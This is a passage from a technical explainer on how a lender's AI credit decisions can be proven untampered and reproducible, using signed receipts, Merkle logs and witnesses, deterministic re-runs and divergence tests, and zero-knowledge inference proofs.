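She must get the lender's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as a regulator's register. Otherwise a forger could create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt and attach the matching public key, and the signature would pass the check. An early version of Farley's format allowed this, and he banned it after public testing revealed the problem. He considers such a signature worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

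A receipt protects only the person who keeps it, so an authority that inspects the lender's files in June can't tell whether somebody has changed the records of people who threw their receipts away.

The lender can protect those records too by including in each one the hash of the record before it. If an employee changes a record from March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The lender holds the signing key, so it could rewrite and re-sign everything from March onwards, but the new chain would conflict with every receipt it had issued since. If the lender changed the applicant's March record in June, a receipt it gave someone else in May could expose the change.

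Farley points out that someone can remove the latest records from a chain and it will still pass every check. To detect this, a verifier needs a signed count of the records, kept somewhere the lender can't change it. Chains are also slow to check. To connect the applicant's record with a hash that the lender published on 31 December, a verifier would have to go through every record in between, about 800,000 if decisions are spread evenly over the year. In Farley's format each link covers a whole receipt, so the verifier would need all of those applicants' full receipts.

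### One entry among a million

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the construction for a public log of website certificates. With four records, it works like this:

1. Hash each record with a 0 in front: *a* = H(0 ‖ record 1), and likewise *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. Hash the results in pairs with a 1 in front: *e* = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*) and *f* = H(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*).
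3. Hash those two together: root = H(1 ‖ *e* ‖ *f*).

The 0 and the 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The lender signs and publishes the root, which is only 32 bytes long but fixes the content and order of all the records.

Suppose the applicant's record is the third. To show that it is in the tree, the lender sends her the hashes *d* and *e*, which together form an **inclusion proof**. She computes *c* from her own record, then *f* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *e* and *f*, and compares her result with the published root. To change her record after publishing the root, the lender would have to find a collision.

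The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so one entry among 1,000,000 needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The applicant sees nobody else's record, but one of the hashes is usually that of the neighbouring record in the tree, so the lender must make sure that she can't work out that record by guessing its contents.

The log also grows every day. If the lender publishes a new root each evening, it has to show that the new tree still contains all the old records, unchanged and in the same order. It does this with a **consistency proof**. Say the log had the four records above on Monday and gained three more on Tuesday. The lender sends *g*, the combined hash of the three new ones, and anyone who kept Monday's root can check that

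H(1 ‖ Monday's root ‖ *g*) = Tuesday's root.

If the lender had altered one of Monday's records, the check would fail. Some checks need more hashes (going from three records to seven takes four), but checking a log of a million records never takes more than 21. The lender publishes the number of records with each root, so it can't drop the latest ones without detection either.

These published roots may stay secure longer than the signatures. Someone who learns to forge the lender's signatures still couldn't make a false receipt match a root that other people had saved. Farley expects hash-based structures like this to remain secure against quantum computers.

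### Witnesses

A dishonest lender could keep two logs, showing the applicant one that contains her real record and the regulator one that makes the lender look better. Each log would pass all the checks above. Laurie and colleagues admit that their design doesn't prevent this, so users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

One solution is to use independent witnesses, such as a university, a consumer group or a regulator. Every evening, a witness receives the new root and a consistency proof, checks them against the last root it signed, and signs the new one. An honest witness won't sign two roots that conflict. It handles a few hundred bytes a day and sees no records, so the lender can't object on grounds of confidentiality.

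Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the lender to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose there are five witnesses and the applicant accepts any root with three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures, so the lender needs only one dishonest witness to sign both. If the applicant insists on four signatures, the two roots need eight, and at least three witnesses would have to sign both. But the lender then can't publish an acceptable root on an evening when two witnesses are offline.

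### What the record should contain

A log protects only what the lender puts in it. For an AI decision, the signed record should tie together at least the following:

| Item | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|
| Time | Shows which model and rules should have applied |
| Hash of the input, including the features or prompt | Lets the applicant or an expert check which data the lender says it used |
| Model version, as a hash of the weights | Allows comparison with the approved model |
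| Settings and random seed | Allow an expert to repeat the run |
| Rule version, as a hash | Fixes the threshold and other rules in force |
| Output | Fixes the score as well as the refusal |
| Human reviewer | Shows who confirmed or changed the outcome, and when |

The lender writes the time on each record itself, so it could backdate one. The root published each evening proves that the records it covers existed by then. If a record also includes the previous evening's root, which nobody could have predicted, it can't be older than that root. The two roots narrow the time to about a day. Bicakci gets a more exact time for each grant evaluation from an independent timestamping authority.

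The hash of the rules is useful only if a verifier can recompute it. Farley requires the issuer to hash each rule file separately and then hash the list of results. If the issuer joined the files together instead, a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" would give the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". He also says that the hash is just an opaque label if the issuer doesn't publish how it was computed.

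Farley designed his format for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a database. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* proposes another format. Its receipt has a field for who approved an action and when, which would suit the lender's second signature. But the receipt identifies the model only by vendor and name, and neither format defines a field for the random seed. These are reasonable choices for recording what an agent did, but a lender would have to add a more precise model identifier and the seed before an expert could repeat a credit decision.

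### Guessable data and the right to erasure

An outsider could guess the applicant's monthly income from a plain hash as easily as her missed payments. Hashing the whole form gives only limited protection, because a former husband may know everything on it except her income.

The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number like the one in a commitment. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each field and arranges each receipt's fields in their own small Merkle tree. The applicant could then give a debt adviser her income, its salt and a short inclusion proof while keeping her date of birth private.

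Toraman instead allows a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. One key covers a whole organisation. This works well against outsiders, but if the lender gave the applicant the key to check her own record, she could also use it to guess at other people's, so separate salts are better for individual disputes.

Tamper-evident logs can also conflict with EU law, which in some circumstances lets people require an organisation to erase their data. Nobody can delete an entry from a Merkle tree without changing the root. The lender can avoid much of the problem by logging only salted hashes and keeping the data and salts in an ordinary database. To erase someone's data, it deletes both from the database, and the hash left in the log then can't be used to guess the data. Farley lets an issuer derive all of one person's salts from a single secret, provided that erasing it doesn't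 affect anyone else's records.

Salting doesn't settle the legal question of whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data. Erasure also destroys evidence, because a lender that has deleted the applicant's data and salts can show that a record existed but not what was in it. A lender with something to hide might be glad to delete them. The applicant should get her salts with the receipt so that she can still open the record herself.

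### Certificate Transparency and its successors

Certificate Transparency deals with a similar problem. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the bank's customers are at risk, and the bank may never find out. Laurie and colleagues describe public logs of these certificates. The bank can watch the logs for any certificate in its name that it didn't ask for, though the logs don't prevent bad certificates from being issued.

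Two features of this system are hard to copy for loans. First, the certificates are public, so the bank can search the log for its own name. A log of credit decisions has to hide its contents, so outsiders can't spot anything odd in it. Second, the designers intend browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log them. A loan applicant can't reject an unlogged refusal in the same way, so a law would have to supply the incentive, for instance by requiring a receipt with every refusal.

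The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has extended the idea to other signed statements under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare the process to notarisation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026). An organisation signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. If the statement is sensitive, the organisation can send only a hash of it. It can also register the same statement with several services, so that nobody has to rely on a single service.

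SCITT was designed for software suppliers, but a lender could use such a service to publish its evening roots or its January commitment to the approved model. Bicakci similarly suggests that grant agencies sign a list of the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt and place it in a transparency log when they adopt the policy. Using a log seems more practical than publishing a newspaper notice, although Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

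The SCITT architecture became an IETF standards-track document in June 2026. The receipt formats for AI agents are much less settled. Farley's and Toraman's are individual drafts, which the IETF hasn't endorsed, and both men have software that implements their own proposals. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), also an individual draft, matches the fields of such receipts to legal requirements, including the AI Act's logging duties.

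### Signatures on a model's reasoning

Anthropic and Google already attach something they call a signature to parts of their models' output. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the model then uses a tool, such as a credit bureau lookup, the customer's software has to send the reasoning back to the vendor with the tool's result so that the model can continue. The customer could alter the reasoning before sending it back.

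To prevent this, Anthropic returns each block of reasoning from its model, Claude, with a signature field. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud, says the field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the vendor's system uses it to verify that Claude generated the block. Google's version, described in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), also covers the model's tool calls. One Gemini 3 model rejects the customer's next request if a required signature is missing.

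Anyone with the public key can check an ordinary digital signature. According to the blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, Anthropic keeps the key to the signature fields in this output and doesn't give it to the user. The blogger found a 600-character signature in the session logs on his own computer, with no reasoning beside it. If our lender used Claude and saved these fields, the applicant's expert would be in the same position. The expert might send a block back to Anthropic's system to see whether it was accepted, but would then be relying on Anthropic's answer.

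Ansari therefore says that only the provider can verify these signatures. They stop customers from tampering with a conversation, which is what providers need. Even if providers published a way to check them, the signatures would be poor evidence about the loan, because they cover intermediate steps and don't tie the final answer to the applicant's data and the model weights.

### True records and missing ones

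A verifier who uses a witnessed log needs to see one receipt, about 20 hashes and a signed root. She has to trust the cryptography and enough of the witnesses, but not the lender's staff. She then has strong evidence for claim 1, that nobody has altered the record since the lender published the root.

She can't tell from the log whether the record was true when the lender made it. If a server logs the wrong model's hash, the false entry still gets a valid inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only who produced it. The log still helps her, because the lender committed itself to one account before knowing that she would complain. If an expert later finds that the approved model gives a different score, the lender can't change the record to match.

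Signatures from outside parties can support the recorded inputs. The credit bureau could sign the file it sends, and the lender could include that signature in its record. Farley warns that the bureau's name alone adds nothing, since the lender could type it in. The verifier has to check the bureau's signature with a key obtained independently, and confirm that the signed file is about this applicant and this date. Even if both checks pass, the signature shows only what the bureau sent.

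Claim 2, completeness, is harder to show. A consistency proof shows that nobody has removed an entry from the log, but not that the lender entered every decision. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation can register some of its statements and leave out others.

The people affected can find missing entries, because they know about the decisions made about them without seeing the log. An applicant with a refusal letter can ask for an inclusion proof, and if the lender can't provide one, the letter and the missing proof are evidence against the lender. A signed receipt is stronger evidence than a letter, because the lender can't dismiss it as a forgery. If the lender leaves out 100 refusals, and each refused applicant has an independent 2 per cent chance of checking, the chance that at least one of those 100 applicants checks is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. For a single missing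 refusal, it is 2 per cent. Few people will want to compute hashes, so a consumer group or an app would probably have to do it for them.

Receipts don't expose everything. The log could contain two contradictory records for the same application, each with a valid inclusion proof, unless the design gives every application number one fixed place in the tree. If the lender scores the applicant twice and discards the 7.6, she gets a receipt for the 9.1 and has no reason to suspect another run. The lender could make this harder by logging her data, the model version, the settings and the random seed before it runs the model, so that a second run should give the same score.

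## Running the model again to check an output

If the lender's log records the applicant's data, the model version, the settings and the random seed, someone else can repeat the run. The verifier loads the weights, checks them against the lender's commitment to its approved model, enters the logged data and compares the new score with the recorded 9.1 per cent. A match shows that the approved model gives this result for this data, which establishes claims 4 and 5 for the applicant's purposes.

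Some systems look up information during a run, such as a credit file from a credit bureau. When the verifier runs the model again, it feeds in the recorded reply instead of asking the bureau again. As *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out, this tests only whether the output is consistent with the recorded reply, not whether the bureau sent that reply.

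A traditional scoring model is easy to check because the verifier needs a few megabytes of weights and an ordinary computer, and the new score should match the original to many decimal places. Language models are harder to check because two runs of the same model can produce different text even when nobody has tampered with either.

### Why honest runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software then either takes the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, favouring those with higher logits. Random draws are one reason two runs can differ, but a verifier who knows the seed can repeat them.

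Rounding causes more trouble. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch, and they divide up the work differently for batches of different sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that involves adding four numbers. If the request is alone, two parts of the chip share the sum and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a batch of four requests, one part of the chip handles the whole sum and computes *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from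 left to right. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), on the serving software SGLang, calls varying batch sizes the largest source of differences between runs.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same logit. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one candidate's logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of two tokens. The rest of the text then changed, since each token depends on those before it. The paper also reports a test in which a model was given 188 tasks that required it to issue a command to other software. In two of them, changing only the shape of the batch changed the command.

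If the lender's approved model gives the applicant 7.9 or 8.1 per cent depending on who else applied in the same second, no re-run can establish which score was correct. But re-running the model can show that the lender's refusal was partly due to chance, which she and a regulator would probably want to know.

The type of chip also affects the output. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, compared the A100 and the H100, two generations of Nvidia chips. The logits differed by about one part in ten million, and no output matched bit for bit. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, for each of seven chip types, ten runs on the same type were identical. Runs on different products with the same architecture, such as the H100 and the H200, also matched. So the verifier can use a different machine from the lender's, provided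 its chip has the same architecture.

### Making every run identical

EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, aims to remove all these differences. The request specifies the exact software package, chip type, driver version, sampling settings and seed, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. Alves and colleagues, who work for the company, ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of each run. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs, so a verifier can check an output by comparing two hashes. Responses took about 1.8 per cent longer than with standard software.

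As with an auditor's clean sample, a perfect record over 10,000 runs does not rule out rare failures, which could still occur in up to about 0.03 per cent of cases. Faulty memory changed some results during testing, and Alves and colleagues now require error-correcting memory. A verifier who finds a mismatch should therefore repeat the run on another machine before accusing the lender.

Popular serving programs such as SGLang and vLLM now have deterministic modes, which split up each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. These modes are slower. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second when working through a queue of requests. In another test, 11 requests shared a server and only one needed a reproducible answer. Speed fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, because the whole batch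 had to use the slower mode.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates text the fast way and then rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of the additions can't change. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it and regenerates everything after it. It rechecks only requests marked as needing reproducible answers. In the 11-request test, the server's throughput was 911 tokens a second. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by rechecking only the steps where the leading tokens nearly tie. For two models, these made up 15 and 19 per cent of all steps.

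Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch size fixed instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It was 15 to 324 per cent faster than vLLM's deterministic mode on busy servers, but slower when the batch contained one real request and many dummies.

To test CoRun, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, both alone and in a batch of 32. Each prompt produced the same text both ways, but the texts were at most eight tokens long. Such short matches are weak evidence on their own, since Gond and colleagues found that ordinary runs often agree for hundreds of tokens before they diverge. The probability of every chosen token also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence.

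The computing overhead is falling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper on a large Chinese model, reports software whose output is unaffected by batch size and which adds minimal overhead. The lender in the example hardly needs such software, because a million decisions a year is about two a minute, and a lender with its own server could process each application alone.

Whoever reruns the model would still have to test the setup. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt by itself four times on an H100 and got two different texts, until they switched off a component of Nvidia's software. Testing is also needed when software is labelled "deterministic". In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and setup, the same prompt and random seed always give bit-for-bit identical logits. They tested two versions each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. Three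 of the four passed every comparison with one model, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with another. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a computer-checked proof supports its design.

Qin and colleagues stress that a deterministic system can still be wrong. A bug that gives the applicant somebody else's score might do so every time, and a verifier who re-runs the lender's own software will get the same wrong score. To catch such bugs, the verifier needs independently written software, which brings back the small rounding differences.

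### Comparing runs that differ slightly

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have a method that tolerates rounding differences. It measures how far a provider's text departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. Their main version, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the settings and the random seed.
2. The provider generates the text and hands it over.
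3. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's text through a reference copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position. The reference copy always continues from the provider's own text, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random number that the provider's software should have added to each token's logit. The provider should have chosen the token with the highest total.
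5. The verifier subtracts the total of the token the provider actually chose from that highest total. The result is the divergence score, which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
6. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Write *ℓ* for a token's logit, *g* for its random number and *T* for the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. Each token's total is *z* = *ℓ* + *T* × *g*, and the divergence score is

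*d* = *z*(expected token) − *z*(actual token).

Suppose *T* is 1. The token "refuse" has a logit of 5.0 and a random number of 0.2, while "approve" has a logit of 4.6 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 5.2 for "refuse" and 5.5 for "approve", so the model should have produced "approve". If the provider's text has "refuse" there, *d* is 0.3. Rounding could easily explain a *d* of 0.001, but is unlikely to explain a *d* of 5.

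Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each setup. The legitimate setups used different chips, serving software or ways of dividing the work. The faulty ones included a wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature and weights compressed from 16 bits to 4, which a provider might use to save money.

They report the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly. For the largest of the three models, the results were:

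| Tokens compared | AUC, weights compressed to 4 bits | AUC, temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but it is less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature. Evidence builds up slowly because a slightly altered model still produces the expected token most of the time, often in more than 95 per cent of cases.

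The shared seed makes the test hard to cheat. A simpler test measures only how probable the text is under the reference model. A provider can beat that test by compressing the model and adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that host the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow fitted the setups they advertise. The other three diverged more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is therefore evidence that a company uses a different setup, but not necessarily that the setup is worse or the company is dishonest.

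### What a one-word answer can show

The lender's model might produce only the word "refused". With one token, the AUC for detecting compression is 0.528, so the verifier has practically no evidence of whether the model was compressed. The verifier has far more evidence if the model also writes a few paragraphs of assessment.

One token can still reveal a gross error. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching chips, only about one token in 10,000 had a divergence score above 1.93, excluding tokens that the sampling settings had ruled out. If the reference copy puts "approved" ahead of "refused" by 6, something almost certainly went wrong, such as the wrong model, the wrong data or an altered result. But if the reference copy also gives "refused", the verifier learns little about which model ran, because many other models would have given the same answer.

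To find out which model ran, the verifier needs more data from the run than the final answer. If runs are exactly reproducible, a hash of the logits, the numbers a model computes for every token it could produce next, is enough, because a different model would practically never give the same numbers. For traditional scoring models, a simple equivalent is to record more decimal places. If the lender records 9.1372846 per cent instead of 9.1, another model is very unlikely to match it by chance.

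If runs aren't exactly reproducible, the lender can save a fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. Activation-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses a random projection that both sides can recreate from a seed. The projection reduces a list of thousands of activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between such lists. The verifier computes a fingerprint from the reference copy in the same way and measures how far apart the two fingerprints are.

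For 4-bit compression of the largest model, the AUC was 0.991 with one token and 0.9997 with two. Even so, one word may not be enough evidence to accuse a lender. For thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest samples, the AUC falls to 0.67 with one token and 0.985 with two.

Activation fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A clerk could type "refused", run the approved model over the prompt and that word, and save a genuine fingerprint. For the highest confidence, Karvonen and colleagues recommend also using Token-DiFR, which tests whether the model should have produced that word.

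The lender has to save this extra data and commit to it on the day of the decision, or it could make up suitable numbers after a complaint. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider send the user a commitment to the logits with every answer. The provider can delete the data after a deadline if the user hasn't asked for an audit, so the deadline should leave the applicant enough time to complain. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of the model, so a verifier can recompute a selected block instead of the whole model.

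### Random checks and checks on demand

Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its decisions, and a re-run always exposes the switch. A verifier who re-runs 300 random outputs will catch the provider with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the outputs are short and the match is inexact, re-running a switched output might expose the switch only half the time. The probability of detecting at least one switch in 300 re-runs would then be 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 per cent.

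Random checks, like an auditor's sample, will almost never find a single altered decision. If a verifier re-runs 300 of 1,000,000 decisions, the chance that application 4417 is among them is 0.03 per cent. If the applicant can demand a re-run of her own case, the verifier is certain to check it.

EigenAI offers both kinds of check. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers re-run an output, with no penalty for the provider. In a full challenge, a larger committee re-runs a disputed output, and the provider loses a deposit if the result doesn't match. Alves and colleagues work out when cheating stops paying. If a provider gains *G* by cheating undetected, loses a deposit *S* if caught, and gets caught with probability *π*, its expected gain is

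(1 − *π*)*G* − *πS*.

This is negative if *S* is more than *G*(1 − *π*)/*π*. With 300 random checks and one altered decision, *π* is 0.0003, so the deposit has to be more than 3,300 times the gain. If one in ten people in the applicant's position would demand a re-run, a deposit of just over nine times the gain is enough. Random checks are still useful for finding errors that nobody complains about.

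Re-running decisions is also cheap enough that a lender may not need to sample. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. If each decision takes 1,000 tokens, repeating all 1,000,000 decisions would cost a few thousand dollars. The lender could repeat each day's decisions overnight on a separate machine and compare the logits, which would have exposed the missed update of 12 March by the next morning.

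### Who holds the weights

All these checks require somebody other than the lender to run the model, and the lender won't want to give the applicant the model's weights. Anyone can check an open model this way, but outsiders can't use either DiFR method on a closed one.

An escrow agent, a company that holds something for parties who don't fully trust each other, seems the most practical choice. Whenever the lender approved a new model, it would deposit the weights, software and settings with the agent, which would check their hashes against the lender's public commitments. If the applicant complained, the agent would re-run her case and tell her only whether the result matched. She would have to trust the agent, and if the lender paid all the agent's fees, she would have the same reason to doubt it as she would an auditor.

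A regulator has no commercial interest in the result, but storing every lender's models would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need the staff and chips to run them. A rival provider may already have the staff and chips, but it is the last company that should see the lender's scoring formula. A rival would be a reasonable choice for checking an open model, because the weights aren't secret.

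The agent also has to keep retired versions of the model. Storing them is fairly easy. If the lender replaces a 140-gigabyte model every month, a year's versions take up about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Finding the right chips is harder. CK's case took more than five years to reach Luxembourg, and after that long an exact re-run might need a type of processor that few people still operate.

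Researchers are developing methods of calculation that give the same results on different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way of multiplying matrices that gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip in all seven tests. An existing method that relies on Nvidia's standard library never gave identical results on all three. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers and reports identical logits from a language model on two unrelated families of processor. The lender would have to adopt such a method before making the decision, because the results differ slightly from those of the usual arithmetic.

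A lender that rents its model from a vendor has no weights to deposit, and hosted versions of the same model can differ widely. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's tool use only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it.

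*From Models to Services* (2026) explains that customers of a closed model can use statistical tests only to compare its current outputs with samples they collected earlier. Such a comparison might show that the model changed between March and June, but not whether the vendor ran the right model on 12 March. The lender could ask the vendor to run the model on the application again, but the vendor would be checking its own work and may have retired the model by then.

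The lender has to act before it starts making decisions if it wants to avoid this problem. It could require the vendor to keep each version of the model for several years and re-run disputed cases in front of an independent expert. Or it could choose an open model, which the applicant's expert could run once the lender handed over her prompt, the settings and the seed.

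## Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an output

Re-running a model to check its output requires somebody other than the lender to hold the weights, which a cryptographic proof avoids. The lender runs the model itself and gives the applicant a file that supports the claim that the lender knows weights that match its public commitment and produce the given output from the given input. Her software can check the file without seeing the weights, and with far less computation than running the model.

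The scheme of Kroll and colleagues depends on proofs of this kind, and Luck and colleagues want an insurer to send one with each decision. Such proofs need three properties:

- completeness: if the lender is honest, the verifier accepts
- soundness: if the verifier accepts, the lender really does have such weights, except with a tiny probability
- zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing else, such as the weights

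The applicant needs soundness, while zero knowledge mainly protects the lender. A lender that uses an open model can do without zero knowledge, so the proof takes less computation.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a matrix product is much easier than computing it.

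Take A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but suppose the lender claims C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. For *r* = (1,1), B*r* is (11, 15), so A(B*r*) is (41, 93), but C*r* is (41, 94). There are four possible vectors:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
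|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |
| (0,1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1,0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

At least half of the possible vectors expose any given error, so the probability that twenty independent tries all miss it is at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Drawing the entries of *r* from a larger range of numbers makes each try more reliable.

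Freivalds' check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices in the ordinary way takes 134 billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes 79 million.

The lender must fix its answer before it learns *r*. If it knew that the verifier would pick (1,0), it could put anything in the second column. In practice, the lender usually computes the random choices itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can make a proof without talking to the verifier. But this also lets it change a false answer slightly and hash again, repeatedly. A one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false answer is too high when a computer can make a million attempts, so real systems aim much lower. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error probability of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, for a system that proves the output of language models.

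### From the network to the proof

Freivalds' check isn't enough by itself. The verifier would need the matrices, which contain the secret weights, and a network also performs operations other than matrix multiplication. Sable shows how a full system handles both problems.

The lender first commits to the weights by encoding them as polynomials and building a Merkle tree over the encoded values. This lets it answer later questions about the weights without sending them all.

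It then turns the network into arithmetic over a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. The numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so if *p* is 7, 3 + 5 = 1. Sable's *p* is 2,130,706,433. Wrapping could help a cheat, because an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary numbers. Solberg therefore limits the size of every number so that no sum can wrap.

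Weights are usually fractions, so the lender has to round them. In units of 1/1,024, a weight of 0.0314 becomes 32. Sable's weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, each with a scale that sets the value of one unit.

Some steps, such as taking an exponential, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The lender looks these up in a public table and proves that every value it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the lender looked up 2, 2 and 5. It states how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests at a random number *Z* whether

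1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5) = 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5).

If the lender had used 9, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 9), and no usage counts on the right could match it. For an exponential, each entry combines an input with its output. The check can fail in a finite field, where *p* copies of 1/(*Z* − 9) add up to zero, so a lender could hide a forbidden value by using it *p* times. Sable's longest proofs for its main test model involve 720 billion lookups, far more than *p*, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than *p*.

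The lender proves the layers with the **sum-check protocol**, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the lender claims that 0, 1, 2 and 6 add up to 9. It writes the four numbers as values of one formula,

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*,

where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The check then goes as follows:

1. The lender sends *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1), which is 7*x* + 1. The verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
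2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5, where 7*x* + 1 is 36. The lender sends *g*(5, *y*), which is 16*y* + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, where 16*y* + 10 is 58, and confirms that *g*(5, 3) is also 58.

If the lender had claimed 10, it would have had to send a different line in step 1, such as 8*x* + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the lender with another false claim, and the last step exposes that claim as false. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of *g* at a single random point.

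The verifier works backwards through the network from the output the lender gave her. One set of sum-checks turns a claim about the last layer's output into claims about that layer's inputs and weights, and the next set does the same for the layer before. The process ends with claims about her own data, which she can check herself, and about the committed weights, which the lender opens only at the random points required.

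### What the verifier sees and trusts

To check a Sable proof, the applicant needs the lender's public commitment, the full input, the output and the proof. For a language model, the input includes any instructions the lender put in front of her data. Solberg warns that a proof for a text with a hidden beginning does not apply to the visible part alone. For example, if the lender had secretly added "be strict with applicants under 30", the proof would be valid for the longer text but not for the text she saw. A lender that wants to keep its instructions secret could commit to them and let a regulator read them.

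As with Kroll and colleagues' scheme, she has to trust the cryptography and whoever checked the commitment. She also has to trust the checking software, because a sound method can be implemented incorrectly. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a computer-checked proof of its protocol, but as Solberg notes, testing is the only evidence that its programs carry out the protocol correctly.

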